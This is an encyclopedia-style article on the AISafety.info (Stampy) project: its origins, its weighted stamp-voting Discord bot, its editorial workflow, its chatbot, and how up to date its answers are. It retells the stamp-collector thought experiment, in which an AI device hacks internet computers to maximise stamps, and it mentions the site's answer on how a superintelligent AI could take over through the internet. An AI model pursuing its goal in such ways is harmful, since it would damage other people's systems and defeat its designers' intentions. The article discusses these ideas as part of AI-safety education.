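# AISafety.info (Stampy): a volunteer-written AI safety FAQ and its chatbot

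## What AISafety.info is and where it came from

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer website about the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project. Volunteers write the answers, along with paid editors when the project has had money for them. The project is also called Stampy, a name that has referred at different times to a Discord bot, the website and the chatbot that now takes visitors' questions, so two documents about "Stampy" may describe different software. The developers publish the code on GitHub, where they describe the project as a platform that combines Google Docs for editors, a web interface for readers and a chatbot.

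### The subject of the site

Nearly everything on the site concerns existential risk. AISafety.info's *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* uses the definition of the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a risk as existential if it could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In discussions of AI, the term usually means human extinction, but it can also cover an irreversible change for the worse, such as a permanent global autocracy.

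The second basic term is alignment. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems try to do what people want, even after circumstances have changed fundamentally, with an AI smarter than humans and holding major influence over society. Some people use "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, while others use "AI safety" more broadly to include work on the harms of present-day systems. A footnote to *What is AI safety?* warns readers about both uses.

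A version of AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum outlines the argument that connects the two terms: AI systems far smarter than people may arrive soon, they may pursue goals that do not match ours, and they may defeat us in the resulting conflict. The argument depends heavily on the claim that machines would not stop at the human level. A separate AISafety.info article supports this claim by comparing hardware. Signals in a digital computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, and the computing power needed to create one model is enough to run huge numbers of copies of it afterwards.

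People who know the field reject parts of this. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* quotes Wired as expecting the risks to come from what people do with AI, not from AI acting on its own. The site mostly leaves that kind of misuse to others. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site's scope to extinction-scale dangers from future systems that can outsmart humans and act in ways their designers and users did not intend.

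### What a visitor finds

Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* has a copy of the homepage from 20 March 2026. The page opens by claiming that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Two buttons follow, one for visitors who think "Wait, AI will do what?" and one for visitors who want more arguments. The first leads to AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, which presents the whole argument to newcomers in one article. It argues that companies are racing to build such systems, that they grow these systems more than they design them, that nobody knows how the results work, and that humanity has no plan. The homepage then links to four narrower articles on the speed of AI progress, AI systems that pursue goals, why an AI could win a conflict with humans, and how worried the experts are.

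Below these, visitors can put a question to the chatbot. The homepage suggests a few, including whether AIs are conscious and what the orthogonality thesis is (the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal). A warning follows: "Stampy can be inaccurate. Always verify its sources." AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety, passes the relevant snippets to a language model and displays the model's summary with links to the sources. Readers who already know the basics can go on to four advanced sections on further ideas, predictions about future AI, alignment research, and AI governance.

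The 2023 homepage instead began with a handful of example questions. Clicking one opened the answer in place and brought up related questions below it, which the team described as a "tab explosion in one page". A search box matched the visitor's wording to existing answers by meaning, and visitors who found nothing could ask the editors to write an answer. The team also planned to make the chatbot a major part of the interface, as it is on the 2026 homepage.

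According to the site's footer, Miles founded it, "a global team of specialists and volunteers" maintains it, and it is a project of Ashgro Inc, a public charity incorporated in Delaware. Ashgro is the fiscal sponsor, meaning it lends the project its charitable status and receives donations on its behalf. The similarly named AISafety.com is a partner project with a separate site.

How active the site is in October 2026 can only be inferred from earlier evidence. In March, the team was using the homepage to ask visitors to fill in a three-minute survey to help set its priorities. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new writing on alignment, includes an answer from the site dated 26 February 2026 on representation theorems (results about when a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes can take a mathematical form). Someone was therefore still adding or revising answers on fairly technical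 subjects early in the year. The hardware article on the Effective Altruism Forum, still online in July 2026, directs readers to "300+ other articles" on the site. No later sign of activity has turned up, nor any sign that the site has closed.

### What the project is for

In early 2023, when the team advertised its first paid writing positions, it described the problem it wanted to solve. Material on AI safety was scattered across papers, forums, courses and videos, and directing a newcomer to the right part of it took a lot of hard-won knowledge. The team wanted a single link that anyone could send to anyone. FAQs tend to be either so long that readers cannot find their question or so short that the answers do not help. The site was meant to avoid both problems with a search box above questions that expand on demand, so that the collection could grow to hundreds of answers while each reader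 saw only a few.

*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, a 2023 application on the funding platform Manifund, lists the intended readers as complete newcomers, people who want more depth, sceptics with objections and people who hope to work in the field. The team planned to answer the most common questions with human-written articles. The chatbot would handle what the application calls the "long tail" of uncommon questions, which are too numerous for editors to cover. The site was also to hold reference documents that the editors would keep current, such as an overview of what each safety organisation was working on.

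The team thought the site could do good because better public understanding of AI risk would improve the odds of a good outcome under many different assumptions about how AI will develop. The same Manifund application also describes how the effort could backfire. The views common among AI safety researchers might prove wrong. Or readers might come away believing that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to align, in which case the site would have helped to advertise the technology.

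The editors aim to inform readers about extinction risk without campaigning for any policy, and they try to represent all the major positions where AI safety researchers disagree. Because the content is meant to reflect the views of people in that field, the opinion that the whole concern is misplaced appears mainly as an objection with a reply. That choice is defensible for a site with this purpose, but it means the answers are not a survey of what AI researchers in general believe.

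### The stamp collector

The name Stampy comes from a thought experiment. In Nick Hay's version, *The Stamp Collecting Device*, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes, a stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a device to collect stamps for him and leaves it connected to the internet for a year. The device has a model of the universe accurate enough to predict the result of sending any packet of data. It considers every possible sequence of packets and sends the one that leads to the most stamps, which may involve infecting the internet's computers. Hay takes up the objection that the device would realise the collector didn't intend this, but it would send the same packets even if it did, because it only compares numbers of stamps.

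Miles brought the example to a large audience through the YouTube series Computerphile. TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), an entry in a database of television and web series, lists his eight-minute explanation of "the deadly stamp collector" as an episode that first appeared on 17 June 2015. Its lesson is that people go wrong when they assume a general artificial intelligence will resemble a human one. Miles later made videos on his own channel. In the Machine Ethics Podcast's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, he tentatively called himself a science communicator or populariser and said that he spent most of his time on the channel, which he aimed at the general public.

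### From a bot to aisafety.info

The first Stampy was a bot on Miles's Discord server for viewers and volunteers. It handled questions and members' votes on replies. The work began around 2020, based on a team member's statement in early 2023 that they had been building towards the platform for three years. Volunteers then collected answers on a wiki, and a website at stampy.ai displayed them as an interactive FAQ.

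In 2022 the team began inviting beginners' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly to gather material for the site. It told readers that Stampy was not yet ready to send to all their friends and that it most needed editors. Some people had warned that the Stampy mascot would not seem serious enough to serious people, so the developers had added a second, more professional design to the same website, under the name Alignment.Wiki. The team expected to change address again, to aisafety.info, and asked for opinions.

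That move had happened by the following spring. The first progress report from the paid editors, *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023), introduces the AI Safety Info website "and its more playful clone Stampy", so for a time the project ran two versions of the site, one with the cartoon and one without. In an April thread titled *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, the team called aisafety.info Stampy's "professional-looking face" and repeated the old joke that he was there to teach everyone about stamp maximisation, or rather AGI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the broad abilities of a human mind.

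The chatbot was the last part of the project to appear. At the start of 2023 it was still one of the team's distant goals, but a prototype was running at chat.stampy.ai by 13 April, when volunteers presented the slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023). The slides distinguish three things that shared a name: the Discord bot, the curated website at stampy.ai and aisafety.info, and the chatbot, which was also at chat.aisafety.info. The prototype was one of five chatbots listed for demonstration that day, and the presenters were already asking how to integrate the different versions.

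### The soft launch, and the launch that was to follow

Later in 2023 the team decided the site was ready for a limited audience. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Two rounds of the distillation fellowship, a three-month paid programme for writers and editors, had contributed to these answers. In the post, the team asked for criticism, especially from experts on the subjects covered.

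That year, Miles was to control quality, and Steven Kaas led the paid editors and developed the systems that kept the answers accurate and readable. According to the Manifund application, a community manager known as plex had been "the glue holding the project together" for two and a half years. Chris Canal, who had a background in software management and machine learning, was ready to lead the developers, who until then had worked on the site in their free time.

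The team planned a full launch next, with Miles presenting the site in a video on his channel, which had a far larger audience than the forums. When a commenter on the application asked how the team would publicize the site, Kaas called this the "hard launch" and listed some smaller promotion efforts, including collaborations with AISafety.com and the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group.

The hard launch, in that form, probably never took place. No announcement of it has been found. In June 2024 Miles released a video about the past year's developments in AI, and a description from the time says his previous video had come out a year earlier, so a launch video in the months after the soft launch is unlikely. The strongest evidence comes from *Keep Stampy Alive*, a later, undated appeal on the donation site Every.org. In it, Stampy's AI Safety Info warned that the project was "about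 to die" and run by a skeleton crew, and listed "finishing a video with Rob Miles" among the commitments it still meant to honour. The appeal was still collecting money in May 2026. It does not specify whether this was the video promised in 2023, and Miles may have mentioned the site to his viewers on other occasions.

The written collection seems to have changed less than the homepage since then. The team counted 280 live answers at the soft launch and now lists "300+" articles. The newer figure is a minimum, and editors may have merged or retired old answers while adding new ones, but there is no sign that the hundreds of drafts from 2023 became hundreds more published answers.

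## Collecting questions and rewarding good replies

The team wanted the FAQ to cover what people actually ask, so it collected questions, mainly from comments under Miles's YouTube videos, forum threads it had opened for the purpose, and what visitors typed into the site's search box.

### From YouTube to Discord and back

Miles described the first route in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). Viewers asked more questions in the comments than he had time to answer well. He also thought that many people enjoyed a video, would have been willing to do more, and then went on with their lives because nothing obvious came next. So he set up a Discord server, a group chat where they could talk to each other, and a bot that linked the server to the comments. The loop had six steps:

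1. The bot looked through the YouTube comments for questions.
2. Once every few hours, it posted one of them in a channel on the server.
3. Members discussed what the answer should be.
4. One of them wrote a reply and told the bot to post it.
5. Other members reacted to the reply with a stamp emoji, which counted as a vote, and the bot held the reply until it had enough votes.
6. The bot posted the reply on YouTube.

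Miles wanted the vote because the bot was replying on his channel in what he called "a sort of semi-official way". Viewers asked the questions in comments on his videos, and members of the server wrote the answers. At the time, the server had about a hundred members with varying levels of expertise, all of whom supported him on the funding site Patreon, and he planned to open it to more people.

The bot may have missed some objections, because viewers often phrase them as statements ("you could just unplug it"), though Miles did not explain how it recognised questions. Members had only the comment to work from, so if it was ambiguous, they had to guess what the viewer meant or use up a round of the loop asking. A reply on YouTube helps only the person who asked and whoever scrolls past it, so the same question can come up again under the next video.

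It is unclear how long the loop kept running. The volunteers' slides from April 2023 still mention the Discord bot, but the description on Stampy's GitHub page does not. No account of the bot passing on YouTube comments after 2021 has turned up.

### How much a stamp is worth

A member's stamp counted for more if the member had a higher score, which depended on the stamps other people had put on that member's replies. Members whose replies others thought worth sending therefore had more say over which replies to send.

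The scores depend on one another, and the interviewer compared the system to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking websites, in which a link from a highly ranked site counts for more than a link from an obscure one. The scores can still be calculated because each member's score gives one equation, so there are as many equations as unknown scores. Miles's own score was always one. He said that the bot put everything into a matrix and that NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, solved the system.

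He did not give the full equations or the number of stamps a reply needed, and neither could be checked against the bot's code. The formula, the other two members and the threshold in the example below are therefore invented.

Suppose that each voter passes on half of their score, divided among the people whose replies they have stamped, in proportion to the number of stamps. Miles has a score of 1 and has given ten stamps, eight to replies by Ana and two to replies by Ben. Ana has only ever stamped Ben's replies, and Ben has only ever stamped Ana's. Their scores are then:

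Ana = ½ × (0.8 × 1 + Ben)

Ben = ½ × (0.2 × 1 + Ana)

Putting the second equation into the first gives Ana = 0.45 + 0.25 × Ana, so Ana's score is 0.6. Ben's is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4.

Suppose the bot posts a reply once the reply's stamps add up to at least 1.2. It would post a reply stamped by Miles and Ben, which totals 1.4, but not yet one stamped by Ana and Ben, which totals 1.0, even though both have two stamps. New members whose replies nobody has stamped have a score of zero, so their stamps add nothing, even if a hundred of them stamp the same reply.

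Passing on only half of a voter's score keeps scores finite. If voters passed on their whole score, the equations would be Ana = 0.8 + Ben and Ben = 0.2 + Ana, which cannot both hold because Ana's score would have to equal itself plus one. Two people who stamped only each other would keep raising each other's scores forever. Any fraction below one prevents this, because each round adds less than the one before. Miles did not say whether the real bot had a discount of this kind.

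Miles said he was not sure his fixed score was necessary, but he wanted it because the channel was his. The illustration does need a fixed score, because if Miles's score depended on stamps like everyone else's, the only solution would be zero for all three. It doesn't have to belong to one person, though. PageRank gives every page a small score to start with, and a server could do the same for its members or give fixed scores to a panel of reviewers. When only Miles's score is fixed, a high score means roughly that Miles likes your replies, or that people whose replies he likes also like yours.

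### Weighted or equal votes

The main argument for weighting votes is that communities change as they grow. Equal votes might have worked well enough with a hundred paying supporters. Once anyone could join, newcomers could soon outnumber the people who knew the subject, and a plausible but wrong answer could go out on Miles's channel because many beginners found it convincing. Weighted votes protect against that without Miles having to read every reply.

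Forums use milder versions of the same idea. According to EA Forum's *Vote strength*, a normal vote on the Effective Altruism Forum is worth one point from a new user and two from someone with 1,000 karma, the running total of points a user has received. A strong vote is worth one point at zero karma, six at 1,000 and sixteen at 500,000. Newcomers therefore always have some influence, and the weight of a vote grows much more slowly than karma, whereas in the stamp system as Miles described it, the weight comes directly from the score.

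Critics of weighted votes worry about groupthink. One forum user argued that people with popular views collect more karma, which gives them more voting power to reward those views, while dissenters get downvoted and stop posting. The stamp system seems more exposed to this than the forum because it starts from one person's judgement. But it was used more narrowly, to decide which replies to post to comments on Miles's YouTube channel, where viewers could reasonably assume that he would broadly agree with the answers.

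Another problem is that a stamp both approves a reply and gives its author more influence over future replies, though someone can write one excellent explanation and still be a poor judge of other people's. A commenter raised the same objection to EigenKarma, a later volunteer-built voting system for which the Stampy community manager plex was a contact. The commenter said they would hesitate to upvote a great point by someone with bad judgement if the upvote also increased the system's trust in that person.

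EigenKarma gives each reader their own scores instead of one overall score. It weights votes by how much the reader trusts the voters, based on the reader's past upvotes. That reduces any one person's power, but it would not have suited the YouTube bot, which had to make a single decision about whether to post a reply. Weighted stamps were a sensible choice there, although nobody seems to have compared the replies they let through with the ones that equal votes would have chosen.

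Besides earning stamps, people could learn by answering questions. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* describes a trial in which four students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, all very new to AI, answered questions on Stampy's wiki for three hours a week over six weeks, or 72 hours in total. They reported that learning this way was more engaging, so they put more into it, and the developers added features after seeing how they used the wiki. The write-up concludes that anyone willing to learn could do the same. The trial supports that conclusion for learning, but it did not test the quality of the answers, and beginners' answers most need checking by someone else.

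### The forum threads

In 2022 the team started a series of question threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, meant to be monthly, for people who were embarrassed to ask. The rules said that askers needed no previous knowledge and did not have to search for an existing answer first. They could also ask something they already knew, to see how others would explain it. Anyone who did not want to use their own name could submit a question through a form, and the organiser would post it. The team asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question.

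In return, contributors had to accept that the project could reuse what they wrote. The team also asked people to post one question per comment, and suggested that answerers write a little more than the question needed so that their answers would also cover similar questions. Both made it easier to turn a thread into FAQ entries.

Writers learned much more from a thread than from a YouTube comment because they could see what happened after the first answer. In the 2022 thread, a reader asked why researchers talk about aligning AI with human values and leave out those of animals. One reply was that the hard part is aligning an AI with anything at all, so the choice of whom to align it with can come later. The reader objected that people's values conflict badly and that some people would happily use an AI to harm others, so success with one person might leave most of the problem unsolved. Several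 others joined in, including Miles, but they did not reach agreement. An FAQ entry can state both positions, but a writer who had seen only the original question might not have known that the standard reply would fail to satisfy the person asking.

Threads could also help editors improve existing answers. In April 2023, someone asked why people who worry about AI say so little about how exactly it would destroy the world. The discussion turned to whether nanobots were feasible, and some participants said they had other scenarios in mind but would not share them in case someone used them. Steven Kaas, the lead editor, linked to the site's answer on how a superintelligent AI could use the internet to take over the physical world, which the team had written because so many people ask about it. He asked which gaps in the argument the editors could fill without helping bad actors.

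The people asking, however, already read a forum about effective altruism, so they were not typical newcomers, and their questions reflected this. One asked why someone should work on AI safety instead of wild animal welfare. Another, who was about to finish a master's degree, asked whether to take an online course in reinforcement learning. A third passed on a list of technical doubts that two or more professors and a doctoral student had about a paper on alignment. Such questions are of limited use to a site for the general public, and the answer about the course depends on the person asking.

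Participation also varied a lot. The April 2023 thread has 173 comments, including replies, while another thread with the same invitation has 11. Monthly threads depend on people willing to take part every month and organisers with time to pick out the useful material afterwards.

### Requests through the search box

The search box reached people who would never post on a forum. A model small enough to run in the visitor's browser matched their wording to existing questions. Anyone who found nothing suitable could click "I'm asking something else" to request an answer. In 2023, the paid editors promised that one of them would start work on any question requested this way, however basic or advanced. They also accepted requests to explain a confusing topic, so visitors did not need a precise question.

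A private request like this is less intimidating than a public post, and it is good evidence of a gap because it comes from someone who has just failed to find an answer on the site. But the editors received only the words the visitor typed. The invitations to use the box do not mention any way to ask the visitor for details or tell them when the answer was ready. Other visitors could not answer in the meantime either, whereas on the forum someone might reply within hours.

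The team used both. One of the editors' monthly updates, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), lists newly written answers and invites readers to leave more questions in the comments. Using both makes sense for a project with few writers, because the team can learn from the box what strangers cannot find and from the threads why an explanation does not work for them.

By the soft launch, the editors already had a large backlog of drafts, and finding questions was no longer the main difficulty. The announcement lists six kinds of feedback in rough order of priority, with factual and logical errors first and suggestions for new questions last. In April 2026, AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* still listed the site as active, but described the volunteer work as making suggestions on existing articles. On the 2026 homepage, visitors' questions go to the chatbot, and it is not clear whether requests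 for new answers still reach an editor.

### When two questions are the same

Because people could submit questions in several ways, the same question was bound to arrive many times in different words. The project aimed for one canonical answer to each question, which the editors publish and keep revising. The search box showed visitors the closest existing questions before they could submit a new one. On the forum, the team asked people to reply with a link to the relevant answer on the site, and to improve that answer if it fell short, so that the next person to ask would benefit too.

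For duplicates that got through, the editors' documents have a heading for "Alternative phrasings" of the question and another for related questions. The process could be informal. The document behind the article on what the site is about lists no alternative phrasings, but a working note at the bottom records that one contributor had noticed similarities to another article, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?", and links to it. The team does not seem to have published a rule for deciding when two questions should share an answer.

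Deciding whether two questions are duplicates is often hard. In the same April 2023 thread, someone else asked whether continuing to make GPT models smarter would be enough to cause human extinction, and if so, whether it would happen through goals that emerge during training, people connecting the models to real-world systems, or the social disruption they cause. This resembles the question about how AI would destroy the world, but the site's answer about a takeover through the internet starts from an AI that is already superintelligent, and this person wanted to know whether current development would lead to such an AI at all. Merging the two questions would save an editor some work but leave the second person without an answer. If they stay separate, editors have to keep the two articles consistent whenever one changes.

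## Writing, reviewing and maintaining an answer

Every answer on the site has a Google Doc that visitors can open and comment on. The most detailed account of how writers turned a question into a published page is AISafety.info's guide for its June 2023 write-a-thon, a weekend of group writing held partly to recruit paid editors. No later account was found, so the steps described here are from 2023.

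### From a question to a draft

Each question had a row in a table on Coda, a service for shared documents and databases, which listed the status of its answer. New writers could take any question marked "Not started", "In progress" or "Bulletpoint sketch". They could also propose their own questions, after asking on Discord whether they suited the site.

The guide's example of finding an existing draft is a search for Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing how an agent and its surroundings together determine what happens. The writer searches the site for the term, finds no live article and clicks "I'm asking something else", the button visitors also used to request an answer. The site then lists unfinished articles on the subject, each with an edit button that opens its document. A visitor who came to ask a question could therefore find an unfinished answer and improve it.

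Before starting, the writer claimed the document in a shared table and in a comment on the document, so that two people would not write the same answer. A writer taking over an abandoned draft could move it below a line reading "Scratchpad" and start again. The site's software left everything below that line out of the published page, so writers could also keep notes there.

Most of the writing was distillation, or rewriting long or technical sources as a short, clear explanation that links back to them. Writers could ask a language model for a first draft, and the guide recommended a chatbot that searched alignment literature. They had to mark the draft with a comment and take responsibility for anything the model had made up. The guide told them not to try this unless they knew the subject well enough to spot such errors. The rule is sensible, but it gives the least help to beginners, who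 would find a machine draft most useful.

Each article normally had one main author, who had the final say over the text during the event. Everyone else could comment or suggest changes. Participants were also asked in the guide to help with each other's articles, and the team counted that help when choosing prize-winners and fellows.

### Who could approve an answer

Writers tagged the @feedback group on Discord when they wanted comments on an answer, and the @reviewer group only when they were highly confident in the text after a lot of feedback. A reviewer then decided whether the answer could go live. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023), the advertisement for the first paid editors, describes the same sequence and three levels of access. Anyone could suggest a change to any document, authors could ask for direct editing rights to the documents they were writing,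 and trusted contributors could earn the right to edit everything.

Neither document names the reviewers or shows how many had to agree. The main author had the final say only until publication, because a footnote in the guide reserves the project's right to change an article later.

Rob Miles seems to have judged the collection as a whole more than individual answers. According to the advertisement, applicants would work with him, and the funding application on Manifund listed him as quality control manager. A team member said in 2023 that the push for public attention would begin once Miles had approved the site's quality. No public document requires his approval for each answer, and such a rule would have been slow with hundreds of drafts in progress. According to the application, the quality might never become high enough for a full launch.

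Reviewers within the project could catch unclear writing and broken reasoning, but they were less able to catch errors that only a specialist would notice. The team knew this, so *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* invited experts to discuss the site's coverage of their field on a call with the editors.

After publication, anyone could open the document from the live page and suggest a change, which an editor then accepted or rejected. At one time, a bug caused some suggested links to appear on the live site before anyone had accepted them.

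### What the project asked of an answer

According to the write-a-thon guide, an answer should usually be a few paragraphs long and link to outside resources. Links to other answers are welcome, but editors can add them later. The guide refers writers to separate style guidelines for the details.

AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, about its newer introductions, describes the intended reader as "a reasonably smart member of the general public". The team wanted the articles to be concise, frank about its beliefs and not combative. The longer introduction has 14 articles, each meant to take three to five minutes to read and to make sense on its own. The shorter one is a single 16-minute article for people who will read nothing else on the subject. Miles was making a video to accompany them, so the team expected many readers who had never visited a forum.

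Two features were meant to keep answers short. Related questions below each answer let a writer leave a neighbouring idea to its own page. A glossary underlines technical terms that the software recognises and shows a definition when the reader's cursor is over one. The definition comes from the glossary section of the answer that explains the term or, if there isn't one, from that answer's first paragraph, which therefore also had to make sense in a small box on another page.

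At the soft launch, at least one reader was annoyed that the glossary underlined the same term several times in a paragraph, and suggested defining only the first instance. An editor replied that this was reasonable but that people who skipped the first instance might never learn that a definition existed.

The same reader tried to read the site's opening section as someone who knew nothing about AI would. The section began by describing AI systems as "increasingly capable", and the reader asked, "Capable of what?" The editor agreed to add some text and links, but explained that a short overview leaves gaps in the argument, and filling every gap makes it too long or forces it to cover less. A rule about length can't settle this, so writers had to decide for each answer.

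### How published answers compare with the guidance

AISafety.info's introductory answer *What is AI alignment?* shows the editors struggling with precision. An older copy discusses in its main text whether the word "alignment" applies to current systems. It says ChatGPT can produce abuse because it learned to predict abusive text from the internet, but usually "chooses" not to because of its later training. In that sense, it is mostly aligned with what OpenAI intended. The text then warns that future systems may not fit this simple picture. A later copy puts some of its cautions in footnotes. One says the article will only try to convey a basic idea. Another explains that an AI's "preferences" and "values" are just the outcomes it tends to choose, with no suggestion of emotion or morality. This suits the intended reader better, although someone who skips the footnotes could take those words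 too literally.

AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours*, from the newer introduction, is easier to follow. Its first sentence defines the alignment problem as making AI goals match our intentions. To explain how people use "alignment" for present-day systems, it uses the examples of whether a company can stop its AI from using ethnic slurs or advising someone on how to hide a corpse. A newcomer can understand both without knowing how models are trained.

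The answer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* departs furthest from the guidance. A copy from May 2026 is a reasonable length, at about 800 words including footnotes. It opens with a direct reply, saying that experts on the whole think human-level AI is likely to arrive in your lifetime, and then lists 17 bullet points of forecasts. Several of these require some knowledge of statistics or machine learning. One mentions a "standard deviation of 9 years", and another describes a model that works by "extrapolating training loss" without explaining that training loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are while it is learning. The answer works well as a reference table for someone who already follows the debate, but a newcomer would probably take away only the first sentence.

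Replies to objections make up a large part of the site. AISafety.info's index of tags lists 60 answers under "Objections", more than under any other tag except "Definitions", and another 15 under "Why Not Just", the tag for simple proposed fixes. One article answers the objection that machines might stop at the human level by comparing computer hardware with the brain, using only comparisons that a newcomer can follow.

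A commenter on the feedback request explained that objections are hard to handle in a single article because readers have so many different ones. An article that answers them all is too long to finish, but one that omits a reader's favourite objection will not persuade that reader. The commenter recommended sections that expand when clicked. The team asked whether links to separate pages would work instead, which is roughly what the site already did. The commenter thought links interrupt reading more but make sense for objections that most readers do not care about.

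### One answer in place of many

On a forum, a question collects several replies under different names, and readers compare them. A canonical answer puts one text in their place.

The main gain is that a correction needs to be made only once. For example, the team had also posted the timelines answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. That date came from a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had asked the question in two ways. The 2047 date was the combined forecast of researchers asked when AI would outperform people at every task. Those asked when it would outperform people at every occupation gave a combined forecast of 2116.

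Another commenter linked to an analysis that combined the two sets of answers. The team then revised its text, and the May 2026 copy gives both dates and a combined median of 2073. A reader aged 30 in 2026 would be 77 by then, and one aged 50 would be 97, so whether the opening sentence about "your lifetime" is true depends on the reader's age. An editor acknowledged the tension but still thought the sentence was true on the whole. He argued that the later date might partly reflect obstacles to using AI in jobs, in which case the earlier date would be closer to a forecast of AI's abilities.

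Other projects can also reuse a canonical answer without choosing between competing versions. According to AISafety.info, its chatbot gives a human-written answer when one matches the question and generates its own only when none does. The partner site, *AISafety.com*, embeds a reading guide from AISafety.info, according to its credits. The AISafety.info team also released contributions under a permissive copyright licence and planned to let outside websites embed its search.

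Copies of an answer do not all change when the original does. The forum version of the timelines answer has a notice that the most up-to-date text is on the website, but its survey entry still has only the 2047 figure. Someone who reads the forum post without its comments will miss the correction that the comments led to.

The clearest drawback is that the published answers do not name their writers, and the footer credits only the team as a whole. A reader cannot tell whether a researcher in the field or a student in a six-week trial wrote an explanation, so trust in any one answer depends on trust in the site. This matters little for a basic definition with good links, but it matters more for a judgement about which forecasts deserve attention. The newer introductions promise "a frank presentation of our beliefs", but it is unclear whose beliefs those are.

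Disagreement is also harder to see in some answers than in others, although AISafety.info aims to mention all the major positions. The timelines page names three forecasters from the same 2023 discussion and gives their median dates for transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) as 2027, 2036 and 2073. A reader can see that informed people differ by almost half a century. The older alignment answer reports that "some argue" future systems will pursue their aims more systematically, and that there is a lot of disagreement. It names no one on either side of this question, so a reader would need to follow links to find out how strong each camp is.

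A single canonical answer is a good choice for a site meant to give newcomers one place to start, provided that editors name the people behind contested claims, as they did for the forecasts. Ten signed replies would show more disagreement, but newcomers would have to judge which ones were competent.

### How much the editors wrote in 2023

On 7 April 2023, the first paid editors posted *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations*, the first of the monthly lists of their work. It gave examples of questions they had answered in March, and they hoped to make the post a regular feature.

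The lists are good evidence that editors were publishing every month, but they don't reliably show how much, since the first contains only a selection. The best figure for 2023 is still the team's count of live answers at the soft launch. Later the team also posted whole articles to the forums and asked for feedback on each one, which gives commenters more to respond to than a list of links.

The tag index gives a better idea of the site's range. Its 86 definitions run from "What is artificial intelligence (AI)?" to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty that is little known outside alignment research. Governance has 27 answers, research agendas 26, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) 17 and careers 16. These counts overlap because an answer can have several tags. If the site has about 300 answers, more than a quarter of them define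 a term.

AISafety.info has separate pages on an intelligence explosion, AI takeoff, the possible speeds of takeoff, and the differences between a singularity, an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff. All four concern how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Each can be the canonical answer to its own question, but an editor who changes one needs to check the other three.

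### Four answers checked for age

Four answers give a rough test of how well the site's answers are kept up to date. They were chosen because they describe current AI or predict its future, and are not a random sample. The copies come from a volunteer developer's web address, so they may lag behind the public site. The timelines answer is the most useful because copies from October 2024 and May 2026 can be compared line by line. The table's last column gives the forecasts listed for the same two questions on 26 July 2026 by Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions.

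| Forecast | Copy of October 2024 | Copy of May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 50% chance | 2059 | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations, 2073 combined | |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 2031 (as of June 2024) | 2033 (as of July 2025) | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2027 (as of June 2024) | 2027 (as of July 2025) | August 2028 |
| Matthew Barnett's model, transformative AI | around 2053 (second quarter of 2024) | around 2033 (first quarter of 2025) | |

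Between the two copies, editors replaced the older survey, added forecasts from 2024, and removed the October 2024 copy's claim that both Metaculus forecasts had been getting shorter. They were right to remove it, because one of the forecasts had since lengthened by two years. Entries can go out of date quickly. For example, the median in Barnett's model moved by 20 years in less than a year.

The newest forecasts in the May 2026 copy were nevertheless from July 2025. By July 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was more than a year later than the one on the page. The page still ends with the observation that forecasts generally seem to be getting shorter. That may be true over a longer period, but both Metaculus dates were later in July 2026 than they had been two years before.

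The individual forecasts are even older. The dated ones are from 2021 to 2024, and half of the ten entries are from 2023. The page describes Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the company. Another entry gives the researcher Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 45% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, a date that will soon pass.

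Newer surveys would not overturn the page's main conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring an AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey came too late for the May copy, but an editor updating the page now could add this more recent and more clearly defined figure beside the one from 2023.

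The other three answers contain less that could go out of date. AISafety.info's *Predictions about future AI*, in a copy from June 2026, explains how people estimate timelines from evidence such as hardware progress, investment and the history of past technologies, but doesn't predict a specific year. The older alignment answer uses ChatGPT to illustrate what "alignment" means, and the example still works. The statement of the site's scope also mentions ChatGPT, as a system that exists today and so falls outside the site's main concern. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the models behind that name, so a reader in 2026 cannot tell how capable a system the editors had in mind.

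None of the four pages shows when it was last revised. The timelines answer does date its Metaculus figures ("As of July 2025"), so readers can tell how old they are.

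## Building and cleaning the collection of texts behind the chatbot

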